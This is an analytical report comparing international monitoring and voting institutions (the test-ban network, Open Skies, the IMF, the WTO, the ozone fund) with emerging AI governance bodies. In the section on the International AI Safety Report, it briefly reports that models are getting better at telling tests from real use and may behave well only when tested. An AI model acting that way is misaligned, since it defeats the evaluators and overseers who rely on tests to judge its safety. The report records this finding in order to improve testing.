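The ban on testing now looks less secure than the network. The United States has not set off a nuclear explosion since 1992, but in October 2025 Trump ordered the military to resume nuclear tests on an equal basis with other countries. His energy secretary then said this would not mean underground nuclear explosions, Mail.ru reported, and the Kremlin promised to match any American test. In February 2026, however, Yeaw said the United States was ready for low-yield tests. A month later another senior official, Thomas DiNanno,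 told senators that the government had not decided what form any testing would take, and he did not rule out underground explosions, according to Reuters' *State Dept* (2026).

Floyd said in April that the risk of renewed testing was at its highest in recent years (Altun and Oran, 2026, *Türkiye, nükleer deneme karşıtı anlaşmanın güçlü destekçilerinden biri*). In his autumn interview he still spoke of a global moratorium, though he feared that a test by one major power would lead others to test too.

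The Trump administration has also pursued a bilateral solution. In October 2026 it was pressing China to agree to reciprocal visits to nuclear sites, according to *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026). If the visits included Lop Nur, American experts might learn more about small explosions there than they could from the network. The other 186 signatories would learn only what the two governments chose to share.

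### Photographs from Open Skies

President Eisenhower first proposed mutual surveillance flights in 1955, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev dismissed the idea as an espionage plot. After the Cold War, NATO countries and former members of the Soviet bloc adopted the idea when they signed the Open Skies Treaty in 1992. Its members have carried out more than 1,500 flights.

The Open Skies Treaty (text at OSCE) gives each country a passive quota, the number of flights it must accept, and an active quota, the number it may make over others. Negotiators based the quotas on each country's size, so Russia had to accept far more flights than Bosnia. An AI agreement could similarly scale inspections to each country's data centres instead of copying New START's equal quotas.

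#### Controlling the camera

The treaty also limits how much detail the flights can record. Ordinary cameras may have a ground resolution no finer than 30 centimetres, so two objects closer together than that blur into one. The limit is 50 centimetres for heat-sensing cameras and three metres for radar. Any new sensor must be commercially available to all members, and a commission of member states must certify it, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. When Russia asked to use new digital sensors in 2016, some critics objected that the sensors would give it an advantage.

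The visiting country announces a flight 72 hours ahead and provides the exact route a day before take-off. The host's experts inspect the aircraft and its sensors, and host officials can fly with the crew. The host can also insist on supplying the aircraft, which would make it very hard for a visitor to hide extra equipment on board. Iraq had no such protection against the alleged antennas in UNSCOM's relay stations. The visitor and the host both receive copies of the pictures, and other members can obtain them.

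#### Who gained most

The United States probably gained least from the pictures, even though it flew 201 missions over Russia and Belarus. It was the only NATO country with a large number of military satellites, according to TRT World's *Why is the Open Skies Treaty, the US just left, so important?* The treaty let its European allies collect their own pictures of Russian forces and discuss them openly. Otherwise, they would have had to ask Washington for classified pictures, and Washington could have refused or chosen which ones to show.

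In May 2020 the Trump administration announced that it was leaving the Open Skies Treaty. It accused Russia of violating the treaty, which Russia denied, and said that satellites could provide the same pictures more quickly and cheaply. The complaint had some basis, because Russia had restricted flights over certain areas. TRT World's *US says it's pulling out of Open Skies surveillance treaty* reports that American officials were preparing to share other pictures with their allies to compensate. The allies might have lost little information that way, but they would have depended on Washington's goodwill for images they had previously had the right to collect themselves.

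After the United States left the Open Skies Treaty, Russia asked the remaining members to guarantee that they would not pass pictures of Russia to the Americans, but it did not get the assurances it wanted. Putin signed Russia's withdrawal in June 2021 (Isachenkov, 2021, *Putin confirms Russian exit from Open Skies Treaty*). Russia's fear was reasonable, because information shared with every member can reach a non-member through an ally that is still in the treaty.

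The flights continue without the United States and Russia, the two countries that most needed watching. RTV Slon's *Od 7. do 11. septembra promatrački let iznad BiH* reported that Romania planned to fly over Bosnia in September 2026 with Spain, Portugal and the Benelux countries. A country without its own surveillance aircraft can take part by joining such a flight, but it will not see any Russian bases.

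### What an AI network could share

An AI body could borrow the test-ban network's design by putting sealed power meters in large data centres. The host country would own the meters, and every member would receive the readings. A site that drew 100 megawatts for two months would stand out, and a small country would see this as clearly as the United States or China.

A training run spread across many sites would be like a muffled nuclear test. If the body watched only sites above 20 megawatts, a developer could divide a 100-megawatt run among six sites and stay below the threshold at each. Splitting the work would slow it down, but perhaps not enough to make cheating pointless. The body would then need other evidence, such as chip sales or unusual traffic between data centres, and the members with the best intelligence services would again know more.

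Power readings would also reveal more than seismic readings, which show little about the country that hosts the station. Engineers at a rival laboratory might be able to tell from a power meter when a company had started a training run and how often the run had failed. A government without such engineers would see only that power use rose and fell. Giving every member the same data could therefore help the leading states learn about each other while doing much less for everyone else. Reporting only monthly totals would reduce this problem, but would give members less to check.

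Even a member that understood the data might not be able to act on them. Kazakhstan's experts could conclude from the 2020 signal that China had tested a bomb, but Kazakhstan has no nuclear weapons to test in reply and little economic power over its neighbour. The United States can threaten both tests and sanctions. An inspection vote would let a weak country turn its suspicion into a decision by the whole organisation.

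### The four questions for shared data

Weaker members learned much that they could not have found out alone. A country like Tonga, which ratified the test-ban treaty in July 2026, can use recordings from every continent without building its own network. This reduces the imbalance of information with the nuclear powers more than the IAEA does, because the stations can detect those powers' tests too. The United States keeps an advantage mainly in detecting tests with yields below 500 tonnes.

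Both treaties kept secrets fairly safe by limiting what members could collect. American critics still accused Russia of using its Open Skies flights to gather tactical information, but that is hard to distinguish from observing other members' forces, which was the treaty's purpose.

The treaty's rules for inspection votes have never been used, so nobody knows whether 30 governments would approve a search of Chinese or American territory. No such vote can happen until the treaty takes effect, and powerful states have had the most influence over that. Each of the 44 countries that must ratify it has the same legal ability to block it, but a refusal by the United States or China also gives other governments a reason to wait.

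The strongest member faced few consequences when it rejected results it disliked. The United States left Open Skies over its allies' objections and kept its satellites. Yeaw answered Floyd's statement about the 2020 event by calling the test-ban treaty "basically a fig leaf". Russia also gave up its treaty commitments easily, but it kept its monitoring stations running. Those stations reveal few secrets, and Russia still receives data from everyone else's. Rivals may likewise keep contributing to an AI network that reveals few of their secrets and gives them everyone else's data, even while they refuse to let it restrain them.

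## Voting rules and real influence in the IMF, the WTO and the ozone fund

Members of the test-ban network can share recordings without voting. When members of a body must decide together, such as on who gets a loan or who has broken a rule, it matters how they count votes and whether the vote determines the outcome.

Three bodies outside the security field use very different voting rules. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries running short of foreign currency, gives larger economies more votes. The World Trade Organization (WTO) treats its 166 members as equals and normally acts only when none of them objects. The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund, which helps poorer countries phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, reserves half the seats on its governing committee for those countries.

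| Body | Who votes | What a decision needs | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMF | All members, roughly by economic size | A majority of votes for a loan, 85 per cent to change the voting shares | For a loan, no single member; for voting shares, the United States |
| WTO | All members equally | No objection from any member present | Any member |
| Ozone fund's committee | Seven richer and seven poorer states | Two-thirds of the votes, including a majority of each group | Any four members of one group, or any five in total |

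### The IMF and its largest member

The United States has about 16.5 per cent of the votes in the IMF. The other members together have 83.5 per cent, just short of what they need to change the voting shares without it. China has the world's second-largest economy but only about 6 per cent of the votes. Members agreed in 2010 to give China a larger share, but the change did not take effect until 2016 because the US Congress took five years to approve it. Meanwhile, China founded the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, where it has more than a quarter of the votes and its own veto over major decisions.

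An AI body that weighted votes by computing power would have the same difficulty sooner. It would need to recalculate each country's share of the votes every year or so, and countries that stood to lose votes should not be able to block the change.

The American veto does not cover loans, so in principle the other members could approve a loan that Washington opposed. IMF staff first travel to the borrowing country with a confidential brief on what they may offer, and negotiate conditions such as a smaller budget deficit or the sale of a state company. The managing director then takes the agreement to the Executive Board, where about two dozen directors represent the whole membership. The directors can't amend the agreement, and they almost always approve it unanimously (Stone, *The Scope of IMF Conditionality*, 2008).

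The IMF's directors do not see the staff's brief or reports on the negotiations. IMF officials told Stone that this secrecy protects the bargaining, because a director who knew the staff's minimum terms might pass them to the borrower. But the American director routinely interviewed the heads of missions to Latin America before and after their trips, and senior US Treasury officials were closely involved in the talks with Mexico, Russia, Indonesia and South Korea. The United States also has more diplomats than other members to follow such talks, and the IMF's headquarters are in Washington. The United States therefore learned what the secrecy rule kept from most other governments.

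An AI inspectorate would have the same weakness if its American engineers reported privately to Washington. It would therefore have to control private contacts between staff and governments as strictly as its files.

#### Easier terms for countries that receive American aid

Stone examined IMF loan conditions in 96 countries between 1992 and 2002 to test whether American influence affected lending. He sorted the conditions into 19 categories, such as banking reform and limits on foreign debt. In an average month, a borrower faced conditions in six categories.

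The records show which countries had IMF programmes, but not whether the others had been turned down or had never applied. Stone's statistical model uses 14,440 monthly observations to estimate a country's decision to apply separately from the IMF's decision to approve. The IMF was an estimated 39 per cent more likely to approve a programme for a country that received American aid. Aid from other rich countries made no detectable difference.

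Countries that received more American aid also faced fewer conditions, but only if they were in enough financial trouble to need a favour. For the most vulnerable countries with capable governments, an increase of one standard deviation in American aid cut the number of categories of conditions by a third. Countries under little financial pressure got no reduction, and some faced more conditions.

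This evidence is indirect, since nobody recorded American officials asking for these favours. The United States may give aid to countries that the IMF would treat gently anyway, for example because their collapse would upset their neighbours. Stone controls for wealth, state capacity and other likely causes, and argues that a hidden cause could hardly explain why aid matters only when a country is vulnerable. That answers the simplest objections, although IMF staff might themselves worry more about an important country once it was in trouble. The 39 per cent estimate is also barely statistically significant, and a count of categories does not measure how harsh the conditions were.

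In *The International Monetary Fund*, Steinwand and Stone (2007) reviewed recent quantitative research and found substantial evidence that major members influence every stage of lending.

#### What a Security Council seat is worth

Ten of the 15 seats on the UN Security Council rotate among members that serve for two years, so researchers can compare how the same country fares with and without a valuable vote. *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (Kuziemko and Werker, 2006) makes this comparison for American aid to developing countries from 1946 to 2001, using 5,425 country-year observations. It controls for lasting differences between countries and for changes in total aid.

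A country's American aid rose by 59 per cent on average while it was on the Council. This estimate is imprecise. Its standard error implies a 95 per cent range from roughly zero to about 150 per cent. The pattern over time is more convincing:

- Aid was no higher than usual in the year before a country's election. It rose in the election year, stayed high during the term and returned almost to its old level afterwards.
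- In years when newspapers paid little attention to the Council, members received essentially nothing extra. In the busiest years, the increase was nearly 170 per cent.

Vote buying seems the best explanation, though the study measures aid and not whether anyone changed a vote. Countries campaign for seats, so Council members are not a random sample, and a country becoming more prominent might win both a seat and more aid. But growing prominence would not disappear when the term ended, and a country can't easily control whether a war breaks out during its term.

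The United States could also reward Council members through international organisations. UN development aid to a member rose by 8 per cent during its term, too little to distinguish from chance, but by 53 per cent in the Council's busiest years. Most of the effect seems to have come from UNICEF, the UN children's agency, over which the United States has long had great influence.

The IMF seems to have favoured Council members too. *Does Membership on the UN Security Council Influence IMF Decisions?* (Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland, 2006) studied 191 countries from 1951 to 2004 and found that a temporary seat raised the probability of an IMF programme by about 20 per cent, even after allowing for economic and political circumstances and for lasting differences between countries. It also found evidence that members received fewer conditions, but their loans were no larger. *Global Horse Trading*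 (2008), a later version with 197 countries, reached the same conclusions.

Tanzania shows how such a trade may have worked. It voted with the United States, Britain, France and Japan on every resolution the Council passed in 1975, and that August the IMF agreed to a loan with weak conditions. In 1976 Tanzania supported several resolutions on which the United States abstained, including one condemning South Africa, and the IMF never paid out the loan. Dreher and his co-authors admit that much of this kind of evidence may be circumstantial. Their statistics also don't show whether the IMF was more willing to lend to Council members or those governments were more willing to apply.

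A strong state that can give aid directly may still find it useful to grant some favours through an international body. Dreher, Lang and colleagues examined UN Security Council votes from 1960 to 2015. Among temporary members, American allies that voted with the United States received more American aid, while less friendly countries that did so received IMF loans. Those that voted against the United States received neither. IMF loans don't need approval from Congress, so they may be an easier way to reward a government that American politicians dislike.

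In an AI body, the United States and China would have the most reason to buy votes on whether to inspect one of their laboratories. Washington could offer undecided members cheap access to its best models, and Beijing could offer to build them data centres. A secret ballot would make such deals riskier, because the buyer could not check how a member had voted, but it would also prevent citizens from knowing how their own government had voted.

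### The WTO and the power to say no

Under the WTO's consensus rule, a small country has the same formal right to block a decision as the United States, but in practice it is much less likely to use it. *Decision Making in the World Trade Organization* (2005) points out that members differ in their ability to maintain a veto. A government that depends on American trade or aid may object in private but stay silent when the chair asks whether anyone disagrees.

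*In the Shadow of Law or Power?* (Steinberg 2002) distinguishes two ways of reaching consensus. Bargaining according to the rules benefits all members and produces roughly balanced results. When members bargain according to power, strong states use pressure from outside the rules to get results that favour them, even though nobody formally objects. Steinberg argues that members have launched rounds of trade talks through rule-based bargaining but concluded them through power-based bargaining.

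The creation of the WTO is his main example of the second way. Many poorer countries disliked parts of the negotiated package, especially the stricter patent rules. The United States and the European Community therefore joined the new organisation and left the old trade agreement, so any country that rejected the package would lose its guaranteed access to the two largest markets. This fits Gruber's argument about strong states that go ahead without the others.

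Steinberg's evidence comes from the history of a few negotiations, so it is less systematic than the research on IMF lending. It also can't show how the weaker countries would have done without a deal. But it explains how countries with equal votes can reach unequal agreements without anyone breaking a rule.

Weaker members have had more success in blocking new rules than in shaping them. Since 1998, WTO members had agreed not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions such as software and films. Richer countries wanted to make this permanent, while developing countries worried about lost revenue. The agreement lapsed in March 2026 because members could not reach consensus, according to Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026). By May, 60 members had agreed among themselves to ban the duties permanently. The other members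 remained free to charge duties but could not stop the 60 from going ahead.

#### How poorer countries fared in court

The WTO ordinarily decides by consensus, but since 1995 its members have had to adopt a dispute ruling unless all of them, including the winner, agree to reject it, so the losing side can't block it alone. *Developing Countries in the WTO Dispute Settlement System* (Nottage, 2009) describes this as a shift from a system based on power to one based on law, and notes that many people expected smaller countries to benefit considerably.

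Poorer countries benefited less than richer ones when dispute settlement moved from the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) to the WTO. In a 2003 article, Marc Busch and Eric Reinhardt compared how often the accused country gave the complainant everything it asked for under each system. The share rose from about 40 per cent to nearly three-quarters for richer complainants, but only from a little over a third to about half for poorer ones.

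Much of the new gap came from early settlements. A rich complainant could bring a team of trade lawyers and a strong case to the first meeting, and the other side would often give way before a panel had ruled. Poorer countries had fewer lawyers and got fewer of these early concessions. The comparison may exaggerate the effect of wealth, because rich and poor countries bring different kinds of case, but the explanation is plausible. If it is right, legal help should narrow the gap, and an independent advisory centre in Geneva has provided developing countries with cheap legal help since 2001. An AI body could similarly pay for technical experts to help a small country prove that a foreign agent had damaged its hospitals.

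Legal help is less useful once a country has won a case but the loser refuses to comply. In 2003 President George W. Bush lifted tariffs on steel after the WTO ruled against them, but he was also facing European retaliation against about $2.2 billion of American exports. Antigua and Barbuda, which has fewer than 100,000 people, won a case against American restrictions on online gambling. WTO arbitrators allowed it to retaliate by up to $21 million a year, and the United States kept the restrictions.

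#### How the United States stopped the appeals

Until 2019, a country that lost a WTO case could appeal to the Appellate Body, which had seven judges. Three judges heard each appeal, and every appointment required consensus. The United States could therefore stop the body from hearing appeals, without other countries' agreement, by blocking replacements as the judges' terms ended.

By early 2018 the United States was blocking all new appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body. Trump's trade officials complained that the body's rulings unfairly favoured developing countries such as China, according to AFP's *WTO chief urges US to avoid paralysing trade system* (2018). In December 2019 only one judge remained, and it could no longer hear new cases.

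Washington had some basis for its complaint that the judges had invented obligations that members never agreed to. Members could correct such a ruling only by consensus, and the country that had won the case would have no reason to join it. A consensus rule can therefore give judges more power than its drafters intended. But the American remedy went much further than correcting particular rulings, because it took away appeals from every member.

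The dispute has hardly moved since. On 24 November 2026, Colombia asked on behalf of 132 members to begin filling the vacancies on the Appellate Body. It was the group's 102nd attempt, and the United States refused again, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). The American delegation said it had identified 56 examples of the body exceeding its powers between 2000 and 2019. Members are discussing reforms, such as making the first ruling final, but the director general, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, says the talks are moving more slowly than she would like.

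At the same November meeting, Brazil requested a panel to rule on new American duties of 25 and 12.5 per cent on its goods. The United States objected, which it can do only once. If Brazil asks again, it should get its panel, and it may well win. But the United States could then appeal to a body with no judges, and the ruling would have no effect. Lawyers call this an appeal into the void. Mail & Guardian reports 25 such appeals, including four in the past year.

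In 2020, a group of members including China, Brazil and the European Union set up a partial substitute, an interim system in which arbitrators hear appeals in disputes between participants. The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026) reports that Okonjo-Iweala has urged Indonesia to join. The United States has not joined, so Brazil can't use the system in this case.

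The WTO still has some value to its members, who had brought 55 new cases by October 2026 despite the paralysis. Many losing countries comply instead of appealing. Countries with a complaint against a much stronger state needed the judges most, and they have lost the most.

### The ozone fund and its equal blocs

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 requires its members to phase out CFCs and other chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Members can speed up the timetable by a vote that binds even those who oppose it. Under the original rule, the winning side needed two-thirds of the votes and had to account for at least half of the members' total consumption of the chemicals. The largest users, mostly rich countries, could therefore block a change.

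At a 1990 meeting in London, members replaced the consumption test with a double majority. A change now needs two-thirds of the votes, including a majority of the poorer members and a majority of the others. At the same meeting, they created the Multilateral Fund and gave its Executive Committee the same voting rule. Each group holds seven of the committee's 14 seats.

On the committee, the equal split of seats matters more than the double majority. When all 14 members vote, two-thirds means ten votes, so the seven richer states would need support from three poorer ones even without the double majority, which raises the number to four. In the full meeting of members, the double majority mainly protects the donors. Nearly 150 of the 198 members count as poorer, and without the double majority they could outvote all the donors.

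The ozone fund's committee normally decides by consensus, so its voting rule matters mostly when consensus fails. This fallback is better for poorer states than the WTO's. A single donor that refuses to agree may be outvoted on the ozone committee, whereas a failed WTO negotiation leaves things as they were.

#### Whether poorer states shaped the fund

The evidence on the ozone fund comes from the history of its negotiations, since there is little statistical work on it comparable to the studies of the IMF. The treaty needed China and India, which were about to produce refrigerators for hundreds of millions of people and could have cancelled out other countries' cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals. Both refused to join without money to pay for the new technology. The United States dropped its opposition to a new fund shortly before the London meeting. Donors promised $160 million for the first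 three years and another $80 million if China and India joined, which they soon did.

Poorer countries also influenced how the fund works. Several donors wanted the World Bank, where they have most of the votes, to manage the money. The members instead gave the fund its own committee and secretariat, with the World Bank as one of several agencies that carry out projects. Almost all the money has gone out as grants, although some donors preferred loans. If a poorer country cannot meet its targets because the promised help has not arrived, it can notify the other members, who may not begin proceedings against it until they have met to consider the case.

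Donors kept some control over the fund. They can spend up to a fifth of their contributions on projects they choose. The fund does not pay to convert factories built after July 1995, so nobody can build a polluting factory just to claim the money. The United States also insisted on a sentence saying that the fund set no precedent for other environmental problems. Donors have paid in more than $4 billion since 1991, and in 2023 they agreed on a budget of $965 million for the following three years.

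It is hard to say how much the equal seats contributed to this. China and India had leverage before they had a vote, because the treaty would have failed without them. Most small countries had no such leverage, but they could also hold seats and receive grants. The voting rule may have mattered most for these countries, by giving them a share of what China and India had won.

#### Whether cheap substitutes made it easy

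Sceptics think the voting rules had little to do with the Montreal Protocol's success. By the late 1980s, chemical companies expected to sell substitutes for CFCs, and DuPont, the largest producer, announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs. Cass Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) cites an American government estimate that phasing out CFCs would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it benefits of well over $1 trillion, mainly by preventing skin cancer, even if no other country acted. On those figures, the United States had a strong reason to cooperate whatever the voting rules were.

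This explains American behaviour well, but not why poorer countries joined, since many of them had less to fear from skin cancer and more urgent uses for their money. They joined partly because of the grants and partly because the treaty restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside it. Substitutes also still had to be developed. DuPont had stopped most of its research on them around 1980, when regulation seemed unlikely, and resumed it when regulation seemed likely again.

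The treaty worked less smoothly where substitutes were expensive. American farmers used methyl bromide, another chemical that damages the ozone layer, to clear pests from the soil before planting strawberries and tomatoes. Richer countries were supposed to stop using it by 2005, except for critical uses. The United States pressed for large exemptions and received permission to use roughly a third of its 1991 amount in 2005. Other members criticised the request but largely approved it. Cheap substitutes therefore seem to have been necessary for the treaty's easy success with other chemicals, while the fund brought in countries that would not have joined for the sake of the ozone layer alone.

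### What limits the comparison with AI

The IMF and the ozone fund provide money, which is easy to divide. If India thinks an offer is too low, the donors can add $10 million. An AI lead is harder to divide, and neither the United States nor China would accept payment for falling permanently behind. A deal could include access to safety tools or computing power, but the most sensitive questions would be about things neither side wanted to sell.

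The IMF studies are also better evidence of how a strong state treats small ones than of how it treats a rival. Tanzania might change its vote in return for a loan, but China would not. Stone argues that states delegate less to an organisation when they expect their conflicts of interest to last, because a stronger rival might capture it. He gives trade as an example, noting that the WTO has much less autonomy than the IMF. By this reasoning, the United States and China would give an AI body less autonomy than either organisation has.

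The ozone fund's equal blocs would not suit an AI body well either. China belongs to the fund's poorer group, so it has often bargained against the United States. In an AI body that separated countries with advanced models from the rest, the two would be in the same group. If American allies held five of that group's seven seats, China could not block anything from within it. China would probably ask to sit with the poorer countries, and the United States would object that a country with the world's second-best models did not belong there.

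Separate American and Chinese blocs would avoid that argument, but each bloc could then veto every decision. For the most sensitive decisions, this would be little better than a bilateral arrangement, although smaller states might sometimes persuade their bloc's leader to compromise.

Of the three, the WTO offers the closest comparison to an AI body, because the United States and China have used it against each other. In September 2020 a panel ruled that American tariffs on Chinese goods broke trade rules. The United States appealed the following month to the WTO's Appellate Body, which could not hear the case because the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges, so the ruling never became binding. China had won under the written rules but gained almost nothing, and it could expect no more from an AI body whose judges depended on American consent.

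### The four questions for three voting rules

Weaker members learned more than they could have alone, but how much more varied by body. The IMF publishes economic data that any government can use, but its rules on confidential documents left the United States better informed than other members about loan negotiations. Under the ozone treaty, scientists outside the fund supplied some of the most important information. In 2018 they reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, were rising, although countries had said production had ended. Measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan helped trace much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the findings became public.

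These bodies offer little evidence on the question about secrets, since they rarely handle anything as sensitive as a weapon design or a model's weights. The IMF comes closest, because a borrowing government that reveals how close it is to bankruptcy has to worry that the US government will find out. Stone's account of the American director's interviews suggests that the US government often does.

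Voting rules made some difference in the IMF, the WTO and the ozone fund. The IMF's staff designed most programmes without American interference, the WTO's poorer members could block new rules, and the ozone fund's donors had to win over recipients. But the formal rules do not explain why the IMF was more lenient with countries that received American aid, or why poorer countries accepted patent rules they disliked. The ozone fund is the best evidence that equal seats can give weaker states influence, though the effect of equal seats is hard to separate from the bargaining power of China and India.

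The United States disliked WTO rulings and disabled the Appellate Body, which also hurt its own interests somewhat. It has filed 124 complaints, more than any other member, and a country that loses to it can now also block the ruling by appealing to a body that cannot hear the case. Washington has evidently accepted this disadvantage for seven years. An AI body could reduce the danger by letting judges stay in office until their successors arrive, so that a member could not remove them just by refusing to vote. A government as powerful as the United States could still ignore a ruling, but it would have to do so openly.

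## The multilateral AI bodies that exist

None of the multilateral bodies now working on AI can issue rulings to governments. Nine countries and the European Union use a network of national institutes to compare methods for testing AI models. The United Nations (UN) has a scientific panel, which reviews evidence about AI, and a yearly meeting where governments discuss it. China has founded an organisation in Shanghai, which was still preparing to open as of November 2026.

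### The network of testing institutes

Several governments set up institutes to test AI models after a summit at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023. A year later the institutes formed a network, with the United States as its first chair. The network's members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States (UK AISI, 2026).

The group began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* presents the new name as a sign of a longer-term interest in rigorous, comparable tests. The change probably also suited the Trump administration, because it had already dropped "safety" from the name of its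 own institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

Britain became Network Coordinator at the same time, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The coordinator helps members work together but cannot inspect them or give them orders.

China is not a member, but it has a counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* notes that the association is unusual in emphasising AI development as well as safety. The Chinese word for safety in its name can also mean security, so a foreign institute might not know whether its Chinese colleagues were working on accidents or national defence.

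#### A test in ten languages

In early 2025, members of the network tested how well two models refused harmful requests in ten languages. Singapore's institute led the exercise, which covered Mistral Large, from a French company, and Google's Gemma 2. Anyone could download the weights of both models, so neither developer had to give foreign testers special access.

The participants translated more than 6,000 requests into languages including Kiswahili, Telugu, Farsi and Mandarin. The requests covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, other crime, and attempts to trick a model into dropping its safeguards. Another model graded the answers, and human reviewers assessed them.

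The safeguards worked better in some languages than in others, and the automatic grader's reliability also varied by language. Even small differences can matter. If a model refused 95 of 100 requests for help with fraud in English but only 85 in Kiswahili, a criminal writing in Kiswahili would get three times as many useful answers. Kenya would want to know this, but a developer with few Kenyan customers might never check.

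The participants shared requests, translations and grades, none of which would help a rival build a much better model. A Chinese institute could have joined without adding much risk, and it would have helped with the Mandarin tests. A joint test of whether an unreleased model could plan a cyberattack would be much riskier.

Even harmless joint tests can prepare governments for more sensitive ones. In an earlier trial, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 and found that small differences in method could change the results. Two rival governments could test the same model honestly, get different scores and accuse each other of lying. Agreeing on a method beforehand would remove one cause of such disputes.

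#### Whose methods the members adopt

In San Diego, the members agreed that evaluators should test whole AI systems, meaning a model together with the tools and software around it, but UK AISI reports that they had not settled how. They planned to compare lessons at a summit in India in February 2026 and met again in Seoul that summer.

The United States has a lot of influence over these discussions. NIST (2026), the American standards agency that houses CAISI, reported that the preliminary consensus in San Diego reflected many of CAISI's efforts, including its draft guide to automated tests. It added that CAISI would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network.

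That could be informal influence, or CAISI may have had the best draft. The two explanations would be easier to tell apart if the other members adopted a method that made American models look worse and CAISI then used it. A small institute without its own draft has little to bargain with, but it can still use the finished method without paying to develop it.

### The UN's panel and its Global Dialogue

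The UN General Assembly created two bodies in August 2025, in resolution 79/325. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses the evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments together to discuss it.

The panel has 40 members. The UN secretary-general proposes them after an open call for candidates, and the General Assembly appoints them. No more than two may come from any one country, including the United States and China. Members serve in a personal capacity and, according to the United Nations, are "independent of any government, company or institution". They review existing research on civilian AI and may not tell governments what policies to adopt. They also have no right to enter a laboratory or demand a company's data.

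The Assembly approved the panel's first 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to two. China and many American allies voted in favour. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against, and the US delegate called the panel an overreach by the UN. Each country had one vote, and the result did not require the United States to do anything.

#### What the first meetings produced

The panel published a preliminary report on seven subjects on 1 July 2026. According to IISD (2026), the panel warned that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. It presented the report to governments at the first Global Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, where delegates discussed the findings under four themes. ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, reports that the secretary-general, António Guterres, emphasized the speed of AI development, the concentration of AI power and the persuasiveness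 of AI-made falsehoods.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres promised that the Global Dialogue on AI Governance would meet "with every nation at the same table" (United Nations, 2026). The Dialogue gives small states a chance to speak, but it can't bind anyone. Officials from four UN offices and agencies support it, and it will next meet in New York in May 2027.

The report may be more useful to small states than the meeting. According to IPS (2026), the panel believes countries will fall further behind if they make policy without scientific evidence. Its co-chairs, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, want all governments to use the report as a common baseline, according to Mila (2026), the research institute Bengio founded.

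Even with a common baseline, some governments are far better informed than others. Britain's institute tests some models before release, while a country that relies on the panel has to wait for research to be published and then for the next annual report. The first two Dialogues will be ten months apart, which is longer than most estimates of America's lead over China in AI.

### Findings that expose few secrets

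The *International AI Safety Report* (2026) came out five months before the UN panel's report. Governments at the Bletchley summit commissioned the series, which Bengio also leads. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition. Governments nominate advisers who comment on the drafts and promote the findings at home. The UK government's list of advisers for an earlier edition includes Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, as well as nominees from Brazil, Chile and India.

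The report exposes little sensitive information because it relies mostly on published research. According to the 2026 edition, models have become better at telling tests from real use, so they may behave well only during tests. Chinese and American testers can both use this finding to design better tests without revealing a model's weights or a weakness in their country's networks.

Seeing the drafts also gives a government some influence. If China's adviser thinks a passage exaggerates the danger of open-weight models, he can object and offer contrary evidence. The authors may disagree, but they have to consider his argument before the report reaches other governments.

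A review of public evidence might establish that a certain kind of training is dangerous, but it can't settle the questions that worry rivals most, such as whether a Chinese or American laboratory is using that training in secret. Even so, negotiators who have read the same report can spend less time arguing about whether a danger exists, which American and Chinese officials did not seem to agree on in Geneva in 2024.

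### China's organisation in Shanghai

The Chinese government proposed a world AI organisation on 26 July 2025. According to CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, the aim was to answer calls from the Global South to narrow the digital divide. For almost a year no country publicly said it would join. Then 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. *China Plants The Flag* (aicentral, 2026) infers that Beijing had done a good deal of private diplomacy in the meantime.

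WAICO is based on a treaty between governments and operates outside the UN system, Caixin Global (2026) reported. Its first signatories included Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa and Serbia. Eight more countries, including Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania, signed at the end of July, according to Qianlong, a Beijing news site. WAICO had 38 founding members by 9 November, according to a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman quoted by Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet.

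China was the first to ratify the agreement, which the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress approved on 6 November. The spokesman said China would now work to get the organisation operating.

#### Its purpose and its voting rule

The agreement establishing the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization is meant to promote cooperation and steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Six member states of RCC, a regional communications body, signed it. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists the main tasks as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source AI. None of these tasks would let inspectors check what Chinese laboratories are building.

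WAICO has a Council of member states, which makes the decisions, and a Secretariat, which carries them out. The Council can make decisions only if two-thirds of its members attend (Magliveras, 2026). The members try to reach consensus. If every effort fails, two-thirds of those present and voting can decide.

If all 38 countries ratify and each has one vote, 26 have to attend. If only 26 attend and vote, 18 can adopt a decision, which is less than half of the membership. At a full meeting, 13 votes can block a decision, so China would need 12 partners. On paper, China has less blocking power than the United States has over changes to IMF voting shares.

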